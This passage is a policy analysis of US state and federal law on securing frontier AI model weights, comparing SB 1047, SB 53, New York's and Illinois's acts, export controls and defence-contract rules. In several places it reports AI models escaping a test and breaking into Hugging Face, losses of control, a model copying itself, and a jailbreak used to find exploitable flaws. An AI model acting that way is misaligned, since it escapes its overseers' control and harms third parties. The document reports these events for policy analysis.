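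The most concrete way a state could obstruct federal action is by acting at the wrong time. Suppose the FBI discovers that a foreign service has access to Larkspur's systems, and wants to watch the intruders for a few weeks to learn who they are and which other companies they have entered. Meanwhile, a whistleblower tells California's Attorney General about the weakness that let them in, and the state asks a court to order immediate repairs. The intruders notice and disappear, so the country loses a chance to catch them even though each government did its job.

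SB 1047 would have sent a company's incident report to California's Attorney General rather than the public, which limits the danger of disclosure, but it did not require the state to consult the FBI before suing or let a federal agency ask for a delay. A state could allow such a delay by borrowing from a federal rule. Since 2023, publicly traded companies have had to disclose serious cyberattacks to investors within four business days, unless the U.S. Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that a new group will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and that group would be an obvious one to request the delay.

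Repealing a special security duty would not remove this risk, because states can already sue under general laws. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it had admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27 publicly. He seeks court-ordered changes to its practices and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

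The suit concerns escaped models rather than stolen weights, but Bonta could bring a similar one after a theft. General laws of this kind give a company less notice of what security the state expects than SB 1047 would have, and they contain no exception for federal contracts and no duty to consider NIST's guidance. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, adds that Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information. A law giving the Attorney General access to a developer's security protocol on request would have reduced the dispute over the subpoenas.

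No federal agency is known to have objected to Bonta's suit. A case that advocacy groups filed a few days earlier is much more likely to draw a federal objection. They asked a court to use California law to freeze the leading companies' new models (Associated Press, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*, 2026). A freeze would directly oppose the federal policy of staying ahead in AI, while an order to guard the weights would help keep rivals from copying the models on which that lead depends.

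## State laws after the veto: California, New York and Illinois

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he wanted a law based on empirical analysis, and he convened a group of AI researchers, who reported in June 2025. According to a California executive order of September 2026, their recommendations were the basis for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener wrote that bill too, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois followed in 2026 with laws that repeat much of its wording. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each also mentions the security of model weights.

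### What each state requires

The three statutes place their main duties on "large frontier developers": *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, signed on 6 July 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they earned over $500 million in the previous year | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
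| Security obligation | Publish and follow their own practices for securing unreleased weights | The same, described "in detail" | The same as California |
| Audit | None | None | Independent audit every year |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
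| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the security obligation and audit |
| Shutdown duty | None | None | None |

New York came close to a stronger law. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature, would have required developers to adopt a protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", including against "sophisticated actors". This duty was very similar to the one in SB 1047, but developers would not have had to comply until they were about to deploy a model, so spies could have had months to steal it during training.

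Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026), replaced the whole text with a version of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed enforcement until 2027.

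California also weakened its bill before passing it. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adopted amendments on the technical ability to shut down a model and required yearly outside audits from 2030. The committee chose that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Neither provision is in the final law, although Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown in his 2026 executive order.

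### Promises instead of a minimum

All three states require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. One of these is the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. None of the three laws sets a minimum standard for these practices.

The word "unreleased" leaves some doubt about which weights the framework has to cover. The more natural reading includes closed models that are already on the market, because the word describes the weights, and a company that sells access to a closed model has not released its weights. A company might argue instead that the word means only models that no customer can use yet.

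California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" protecting model weights and how it incorporates national and international standards. The developer does not have to adopt any particular standard, so the state holds it only to its own promises.

New York's law does the same, but it requires detail, which could let officials reject a vague framework. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017. The office can issue regulations to implement the law and consider further reporting and publication requirements, but the law does not clearly allow the office to set a security standard.

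Illinois also sets no minimum, but it adds an auditor, who sees the developer's unredacted framework and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. To address the worry that auditors would be an ideal target for spies, the law says a developer may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes.

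A law that punishes only broken promises puts the most legal risk on the company that promises the most. Suppose that Larkspur AI, the invented company, is deciding whether its framework should promise that two employees must approve every access to the weights, or only that Larkspur maintains appropriate safeguards. If a manager lets a contractor in without a second approval, the company has broken the specific promise but probably not the vague one, so its lawyers will prefer the vague wording.

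A company can also lower its standards later. It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, no law required it to explain the change. It could lawfully make the same change today if it published its reasons.

The fines are too small to deter a company like Larkspur, which in the earlier example gains $50 million a year by going without better defences. If Larkspur had promised those defences and then dropped them, California would have to prove 50 separate violations in a year, each with the maximum fine, to cancel the gain. New York or Illinois would have to prove 18 in the first year. SB 1047 would have allowed a $20 million fine for Larkspur's first violation. SB 53 also does not provide for a court order to repair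 weak defences, so the Attorney General would have to seek one under a general law such as the Unfair Competition Law.

The security obligation does not apply to models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable they are. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definition that sets this threshold, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold.

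The other group belongs to developers with little revenue. A research company could spend billions of dollars of its investors' money on a powerful model and, if it sold nothing, would not be required to have a framework. It would still have to report serious incidents, but all three laws penalize only large developers for failing to report. SB 1047 would have covered such a company because its threshold was based on the cost of training a model, not the developer's revenue.

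### When a theft becomes reportable

Illinois counts unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California and New York use the same words. Under SB 1047, a theft would have counted as soon as it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

Suppose the Larkspur theft happens in 2028, when all three laws are fully in force. Larkspur's tests have shown that its newest model is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems. A foreign intelligence service copies the model's weights in March, and Larkspur discovers the theft on 10 May. In the autumn the service uses its copy to attack a group of hospitals, and patients die. On 20 November, investigators tell Larkspur that the attackers used its model.

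| Law | Report due after Larkspur discovers the theft | Report due after it learns of the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | By 13 May | Already due in May |
| New York's bill before the amendment | By 13 May | Already due in May |
| California's SB 53 | None | By 5 December |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended | None | By 23 November |
| Illinois's Act | None | By 23 November |

Officials would therefore hear about the theft more than six months later than under SB 1047, and only after it had led to deaths and someone had traced the attack to Larkspur's model. If the foreign service hid that link well or used the model only for spying, Larkspur would never have to report the theft to any of the three states.

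Each law also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft does not become one until somebody is hurt, even if the stolen model is dangerous and in hostile hands. The deadline would therefore not help in May, but it could in November if the copy were still in use against other hospitals.

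A company might not have to report even enormous economic damage. Another category in the laws covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion of property damage, but for cyberattacks the model must have acted with "no meaningful human oversight". If foreign officers directed a stolen model in an attack that ruined power stations but injured no one, Larkspur could argue that it had nothing to report. SB 1047 did not have this gap, because its definition of critical harm included attacks on infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for.

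The narrow definition has advantages. A company can usually tell whether someone has been hurt more easily than whether a theft has raised a risk, and states avoid a flood of reports about trivial events, such as an employee opening a restricted file by mistake. But a broader definition could exclude such mistakes and still include a copy of the weights that has reached a foreign government.

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, exposed the same weakness in a different part of the definition. KQED reports that one of the models was more capable than any OpenAI had released. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned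 of the break-in because the companies disclosed it. Wiener told KQED that choosing the narrower law over his original bill had been a mistake.

Employees may be a better source of warnings than the formal reports. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or "a federal authority" that their company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. For this purpose the law defines critical safety incidents more broadly, to include weight thefts that cause loss of property, so the engineers who guard the weights qualify more easily. If the theft from Larkspur happened because the company had ignored its own framework, an engineer could report this directly to the FBI in May. SB 1047 would have protected disclosures to two state offices but did not mention federal ones.

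Illinois protects such employees too, using the narrower definition of an incident. New York's amended act has no protection for whistleblowers.

### Room for federal rules

OpenAI argued in 2024 that state laws would fragment national policy. It now praises the three states for what it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes this as states agreeing on a common framework while the federal government works towards a national standard. The laws also contain clauses that would let a federal standard take the place of some of their requirements.

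California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer can then choose to meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal rules, but if it breaks them, it also breaks state law. A state could therefore enforce federal guidance that was voluntary until the developer opted in. The developer's framework and its promises about weights stay in force in both states.

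The Illinois clause goes much further because it can let compliance with a federal rule replace compliance with the whole act. To qualify, the federal rule must require equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, and address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois law. The clause does not explicitly require the rule to cover the security of weights. Officials could read "substantially equivalent" to require it, but if they did not, a federal law about testing and reporting might release a developer from its security promises in Illinois. The state should settle this question before it designates any federal rule.

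These clauses also affect who learns about an incident. New York requires a developer that follows federal reporting rules to send the state a copy of each report when it files the report federally. California and Illinois do not require copies, so their officials might have to learn about an incident from the federal government.

California and Illinois also expressly allow officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York allows its office to pass them to other government bodies. SB 1047 had no such provision. But none of the three states has to share reports, and because the definition of an incident is narrow, there would usually be no report of a theft to share.

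Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect their cybersecurity, their trade secrets, public safety or "the national security of the United States". They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Redaction addresses the fear that the documents would give foreign spies a list of targets, but it also lets a company hide the practices it has promised to follow. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full protocol on request, while SB 53 contains no such right. New York's office could require developers to send it their frameworks. In Illinois the auditor sees everything, but the developer may redact the audit report before giving it to the state.

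Only California kept SB 1047's exception for strict conflicts with a federal contract. In New York or Illinois, a developer whose defence contract barred it from showing outsiders its security arrangements would have to rely on the redactions or argue that federal law overrides state law. That could cause serious problems in Illinois, where the auditor is entitled to unredacted material. All three states, however, exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

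The states chose to require publication partly because it is less burdensome for companies, but publication requirements are also the most vulnerable to Trump's December 2025 executive order.

### Disclosures and enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws whose security obligation is already in force. In December 2025, just before it took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework that covers how the company protects its weights and assesses dangerous abilities. According to the law's findings, major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, so much of their work was turning voluntary documents into binding ones. Companies that had announced security standards before the law, such as Google DeepMind, could build on them.

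Outsiders can't easily judge from these documents how well a company guards its weights. They can read that it limits access or watches for large transfers, but they can't test whether it does so every day. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) writes that California must still decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks should contain as it carries out the law.

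No enforcement action under SB 53, over weight security or anything else, was publicly known by early December 2026. The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The dispute shows that compliance can depend heavily on how a company words its framework. California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, but he relied on older, general laws.

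In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It had once opposed the law, and it was the first major AI company to request changes to it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. It also wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Fortune, 2026).

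OpenAI's request concerns models that escape, while Weber was worried about spies, but some of the same defences work against both. For example, limiting how fast data can leave a server slows both a spy copying the weights and a model trying to copy itself. If California grants the request and writes the new requirement broadly, an accident unrelated to foreign theft could lead the state to adopt a duty to protect weights.

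### What remains of the security argument

Weber supported SB 1047 because it would establish protective measures against adversaries. The enacted laws require such measures only where a developer chooses to promise them. The laws are most useful with large companies that had promised nothing, because these companies must now publish a security commitment and keep it. The leading companies had often made commitments already, so the main change for them is that secretly abandoning one is now illegal.

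The three laws give some support to the premise that a state duty raises the level of protection, but much less than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether Larkspur's defences were reasonable given the harm to the whole country, whereas under the three laws it can ask only whether Larkspur did what it had said it would do. If Larkspur honestly promises defences that will stop criminals but not foreign governments, it complies in all three states.

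The laws also do little to ensure that the federal government learns of a theft. If federal agencies heard in May, they would still have time to warn hospitals and look for the intruders, but no state law requires Larkspur to tell anyone then. The most likely source is the protected engineer in California, and a national warning system should not depend on one person being brave enough to report.

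These laws are easier to reconcile with federal authority than SB 1047 was, partly because they require less. They let developers write most of their own security rules, so companies have little reason to complain of 50 conflicting standards. This also avoids much of the earlier argument about who should set security policy.

Ziosi presents SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws, and urges California to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The law will produce hardly any evidence about theft until the legislature changes the definition. A short amendment could require a report whenever someone steals weights and the theft demonstrably raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's office might be able to impose the same requirement by regulation, since it can consider further reporting requirements, but a developer could object that the legislature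 chose the narrower definition on purpose.

A minimum security standard would need new legislation. A single paragraph is enough to require reasonable protections against sophisticated attackers, as the text that New York's legislature passed in 2025 shows. California may have an opportunity in 2027, because its governor announced in November 2026 that mandatory safety standards would be the next step. Legislators would have to add the protection of weights, which was not among the main proposals.

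## Federal controls and proposals since January 2025

The federal government first wrote detailed security rules for model weights in January 2025, three and a half months after Newsom's veto, as part of an export control. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before any company had to comply. Since then, federal agencies have used other powers to control who can use the most capable models and to examine those models before release. As of early December 2026, no known federal law or regulation imposes a general duty on private developers to secure their weights.

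### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of this "diffusion rule" limited how many advanced AI chips each country could buy, but it also made the weights of certain models a controlled technology for the first time. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, including close allies. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

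BIS exempted openly published models and any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. SB 1047 had no such mechanism. A rising threshold makes sense for theft as well as for exports, because a stolen model is worth less once anyone can download an equally good one. But BIS still measured models by their training computation, and its threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used, so the control covered no existing model.

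An exception to the licence requirement let companies based in the United States or a partner country receive the weights almost anywhere except China, Russia, Macau and 20 other countries. To qualify, the facility that stored the weights had to meet three sets of security requirements, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces.

| Requirement | Some of the measures | Thefts it would hinder |
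|---|---|---|
| Baseline security | The controls that federal agencies demand of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data; a yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor; guards or alarms around the clock; no windows in the server rooms | Ordinary hacking and break-ins |
| Security specific to AI | Weights on machines that no other organisation uses; a limit on how fast data can leave through each connection | Copying the file over a network |
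| Staff | Vetting of everyone with access; no unescorted access for anyone who has worked for the Chinese government or military; a programme to detect insider threats | Bribed employees and planted spies |

The rule on outgoing data was precise enough for an engineer to check. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to limit access to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Suppose the weights of Larkspur AI, the invented company, fill two terabytes. Six months is nearly 16 million seconds, so any connection that can carry more than about 130 kilobytes a second would need such an interface. This threshold is far below the one megabyte a second in RAND's example.

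The diffusion rule's conditions were much more specific than SB 1047's "reasonable" protections, so companies would have known what to build and assessors would have known what to inspect. The rule is good evidence for OpenAI's 2024 argument that the federal government had the expertise to deal with security risks.

The exception was weak because its conditions applied only to the data centre receiving the weights abroad. Suppose Larkspur keeps its main copy of the weights in Oregon and wants a second copy in Norway to serve European customers. The Norwegian data centre would have to meet all three sets of requirements, but the Oregon one would not have to meet any of them under the exception. A foreign intelligence service would therefore break into the Oregon data centre instead. If Larkspur never sent its weights abroad, it would not need the exception and could leave its defences unchanged.

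BIS also applied the security conditions to data centres abroad that wanted approved status, which would let them receive American chips more easily. This could have raised security at many foreign sites, but the conditions were tied to chip access and did not require every developer with valuable weights to protect them.

Two other choices in the rule mattered later. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, so a Chinese engineer on Larkspur's permanent staff could have worked with the weights in Oregon without a licence. BIS also told approved data centres that they could still sell access to models over the internet, because it was concerned about who would receive the weights, and customers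 who query a model don't receive them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security conditions. Two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

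The department's second reason concerns the limits on chips, not the protection of weights. The first could apply to the security conditions, since dedicated machines and staff vetting cost money, but the department did not mention those conditions. It therefore withdrew the only detailed federal standard for protecting commercial weights without saying what was wrong with it.

BIS promised to publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement. A year on, no replacement controlled the leading models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that two of Anthropic's most advanced models had faced no export restrictions until 12 June 2026.

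### The letter of 12 June 2026

On that Friday, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export those two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered Anthropic employees who were not American citizens. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

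The department did not publish its legal basis. According to Just Security, the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets officials privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. They had never before used one to cut off every foreigner from a product.

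The government was worried about misuse by customers. Someone had reported a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that officials feared users could then have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

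The ban lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In the meantime, businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

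Mills calls the letter the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights, which is true only if one excludes the diffusion rule. That rule was formally in effect for four months, although no company ever had to comply with it. The letter also went beyond weights by restricting foreign customers, whom BIS had allowed to query models in 2025, and foreign staff, whom BIS had exempted.

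### Why an export licence does not stop a thief

Suppose Larkspur receives the same letter on a Friday evening, while a foreign intelligence service is using a contractor's stolen password to look around its systems. By Saturday, Larkspur has cut off its customers, but the weights are still on the same servers and the contractor's account can still read them. The intruders can keep copying the weights because they do not need a customer account.

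The letter might even weaken Larkspur's defences. If some of its best security engineers are Canadian or Indian, they cannot work on the systems that hold the model until the company gets licences for them, which would leave fewer people to keep intruders out.

Export controls provide some indirect protection. A company that holds controlled technology has to know who can open the files, so it has a reason to restrict access and keep records, which makes theft by an employee harder. But export restrictions depend mainly on nationality and destination, and an American engineer in debt may be just as willing to sell a file as a foreign one. Restricting who may receive the technology also doesn't fix software flaws or secure a forgotten backup.

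The government can make an export control more like a duty to protect weights by making security a condition of the licence, as BIS did in the diffusion rule. Commerce could have offered Anthropic a licence in June on the condition that its defences were strong enough to stop most foreign intelligence services. Mills attributes the department's change of course to negotiated safeguards, but mentions none for storing weights. Even that licence would have applied to only one company, and other developers could have left similar models less well protected.

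The episode partly supports what OpenAI told Wiener in 2024. Federal officials judged that a model threatened national security and used their existing powers to act against it. California had no comparable power over exports, and state officials would not normally see the intelligence behind such a judgement.

A general rule would also have been useful because other developers could not learn from an unpublished letter what they had to do to avoid receiving one. Just Security warns that Commerce may have to keep using one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. A published security standard for all developers of powerful models would be less open to that suspicion.

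### Security as a condition of defence contracts

Congress has come closer to imposing a duty to protect model weights in its annual defence law. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI and to make contractors follow it. The framework expressly covers model weights, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

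The framework has to cover theft, tampering and insider threats, and the protection must be proportional to the harm that theft of the technology would cause. Congress told the Secretary to prioritize the most capable systems, the ones likely to interest skilled attackers most. The strictest requirements for these systems must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's term for computers that handle matters such as intelligence and military command. This standard is probably more demanding than any a court would have drawn from the word "reasonable" in SB 1047.

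Besides weights, Section 1513 requires contractors to secure source code and the details of the methods used to develop a system, which are part of what RAND calls algorithmic insights. SB 1047 did not clearly protect these.

Section 1513 applies to AI systems "acquired" by the Defense Department and to all the components involved in developing and running them. Depending on how officials interpret "acquired," it could close the gap that the Pentagon's older security rules left around commercial models.

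If Larkspur installs a copy of its model on a military network, the Pentagon has plainly acquired the system. If military staff only use Larkspur's ordinary online service, its lawyers could argue that the Pentagon has bought a service without acquiring the system behind it. The government has a good reply, because the section also applies to companies that host AI for the Pentagon, and its list of components includes the weights. Under this broader reading, Larkspur would have to protect the weights it uses to serve the Pentagon. If the same stored copy also serves other customers, the better defences benefit the whole country.

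Even the broader reading leaves out Larkspur's next model while it is in training, since nobody has acquired it yet, and any developer that does not work for the Pentagon. If a designation such as Anthropic's keeps a company out of defence contracts, section 1513 does not cover its weights, although foreign spies may want them as much as before. A contract condition therefore protects models according to who buys them rather than what they can do, which determines the danger from a theft.

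The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's requirements to influence the wider market because the department buys so much (*CMMC for AI?*, 2026). This is plausible, since a developer may find it cheaper to protect all its weights to one standard than to run two systems. But Congress told the Secretary to tailor the requirements narrowly to the technology each contractor handles, which gives companies an argument against applying the stricter rules to the rest of their business.

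The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress thus recognised that strong protection can slow American AI development, the concern that Lofgren and OpenAI raised about SB 1047 as a whole, but it still required contractors to meet security standards. This is evidence against the view that any binding rule must do more harm than good to national security.

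No contract rule under section 1513 is publicly known to be in force yet. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, and required only a status update by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring compares section 1513 with the Pentagon's existing certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence law and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, AI developers would not face binding requirements until about the end of 2031. The Pentagon could move faster this time because Congress told it to extend the existing scheme.

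Other sections of the same law apply to the department itself. Section 1512 required the Secretary to adopt a security policy for the Pentagon's AI within 180 days and to report on threats by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the models that the department develops or buys, and section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and other companies in hostile countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. These measures may protect the military from unsafe AI, but they do not require commercial developers to guard their weights.

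### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order made it national policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". This is very close to the aim of a state protection duty, but the order does not instruct developers to secure their models.

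Section 3 of the order deals with what a new model could do in a cyberattack. Officials had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners.

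Trump chose to identify dangerous models by testing their cyber abilities, which is a better method than SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. The definition can cover an efficiently trained model that is very good at hacking, and it need not cover a large model with weak abilities. This partly answers Newsom's complaint that a measure of computation does not reflect risk. A state would find the definition hard to borrow, though, because the test is classified and considers only cyber abilities, so it might miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

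Under the framework, the government would also see a model only once it is finished or nearly finished, often months after the weights become worth stealing. The order directs officials to examine the model's abilities but does not direct them to inspect the servers where the developer keeps it.

The only security conditions in section 3 require cybersecurity and protection against insiders when a developer gives federal officials access to its model. This is a sensible precaution. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and Nancy Mace had raised the same worry about Biden's reporting requirement. But a developer could comply fully with the framework and still leave its own copy of the model poorly protected.

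Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Commerce demanded licences from Anthropic ten days later. That demand is legally compatible with the disclaimer if the department relied on export law, since the disclaimer covers only the powers in that section. But a developer that saw Anthropic lose access to its customers has a strong reason to volunteer. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

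On 13 October, more than two months after the deadline, the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials may be privately asking developers about their security. But companies can decline to take part, so the framework places no legal duty on them, and the public cannot tell whether participants have agreed to protect their weights.

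National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June, deals more directly with the developers' own security. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the head of national intelligence to work with industry to improve the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. Like Biden's memorandum of October 2024, it does not require companies to accept the help.

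Such help could be valuable, because the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no private company does. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that the agency offer developers and data centres voluntary monitoring for threats to frontier weights. It also proposes a small trial of highly secure systems for running models, to find out what they would cost. Both proposals would work well alongside a protection duty, because a company that has to secure its weights would have more reason to accept the NSA's offer, and a trial would give courts and regulators better evidence of what is reasonable to demand.

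### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed several broader laws. The most detailed is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Four other members from both parties joined them in releasing the 269-page text (Roll Call, 2026). Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI.

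The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists the main subjects of the draft's rules for frontier models as transparency, serious incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and independent organisations that verify developers' work. The list does not include a minimum standard for protecting weights. The draft is therefore similar in structure to the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

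The June draft would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years. This ban could block a state duty to protect weights, just as it could block a state off-switch duty. State laws already in force might also lose their provisions on weights.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the desire for greater uniformity among the main reasons for the bill. A single national rule would spare Larkspur from dealing with several state regulators. But uniform publication and reporting duties would set no minimum standard for preventing theft, so every developer could choose its own level of security. If Congress passed those duties together with the three-year bar, California could not set a minimum standard until the bar expired.

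Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, reached a similar judgement about the bill as a whole. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called the draft "the best federal frontier AI safety framework yet proposed" but argued that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption of state laws. Congress could fix the bill's treatment of weight security by adding a federal duty to protect weights, as Romney's 2024 bill would have done, or by letting states keep their own.

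Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, according to Mills. The agency would then assess whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

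This bill would replace Trump's voluntary reviews with mandatory ones, but the reviews would still test what the model can do. An NSA test would be better informed than a developer's. But like the safety tests that Wiener defended in 2024, it would not require anyone to guard the weights, and it would take place only shortly before release.

In describing the bill, Mills mentions neither a standard for storing weights nor a clause that would override state law. If the final text has no such clause, a state protection duty could operate alongside the federal law without much difficulty. The NSA would examine the finished model, while California would require the company to guard it from the start of training. The state would need to keep its auditors from seeing classified results.

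None of the broad AI bills proposed in 2026 had reached a vote of the full House or Senate when Mills wrote in September. The bill that would let Homeland Security shut down models would not require developers to secure them either. OpenAI published its own "blueprint for a federal framework", *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. The company was still proposing a federal system nearly two years after it told Wiener to leave national security to the federal government.

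### The predictions of 2024

Wiener's doubt that Congress would act has proved largely correct. Since August 2024, Congress has passed one provision that expressly requires some private companies to protect weights. It applies only through defence contracts, and the Pentagon has yet to put the necessary rules into force. Developers without such a contract have no greater federal duty to protect their weights than they had when Newsom vetoed the bill.

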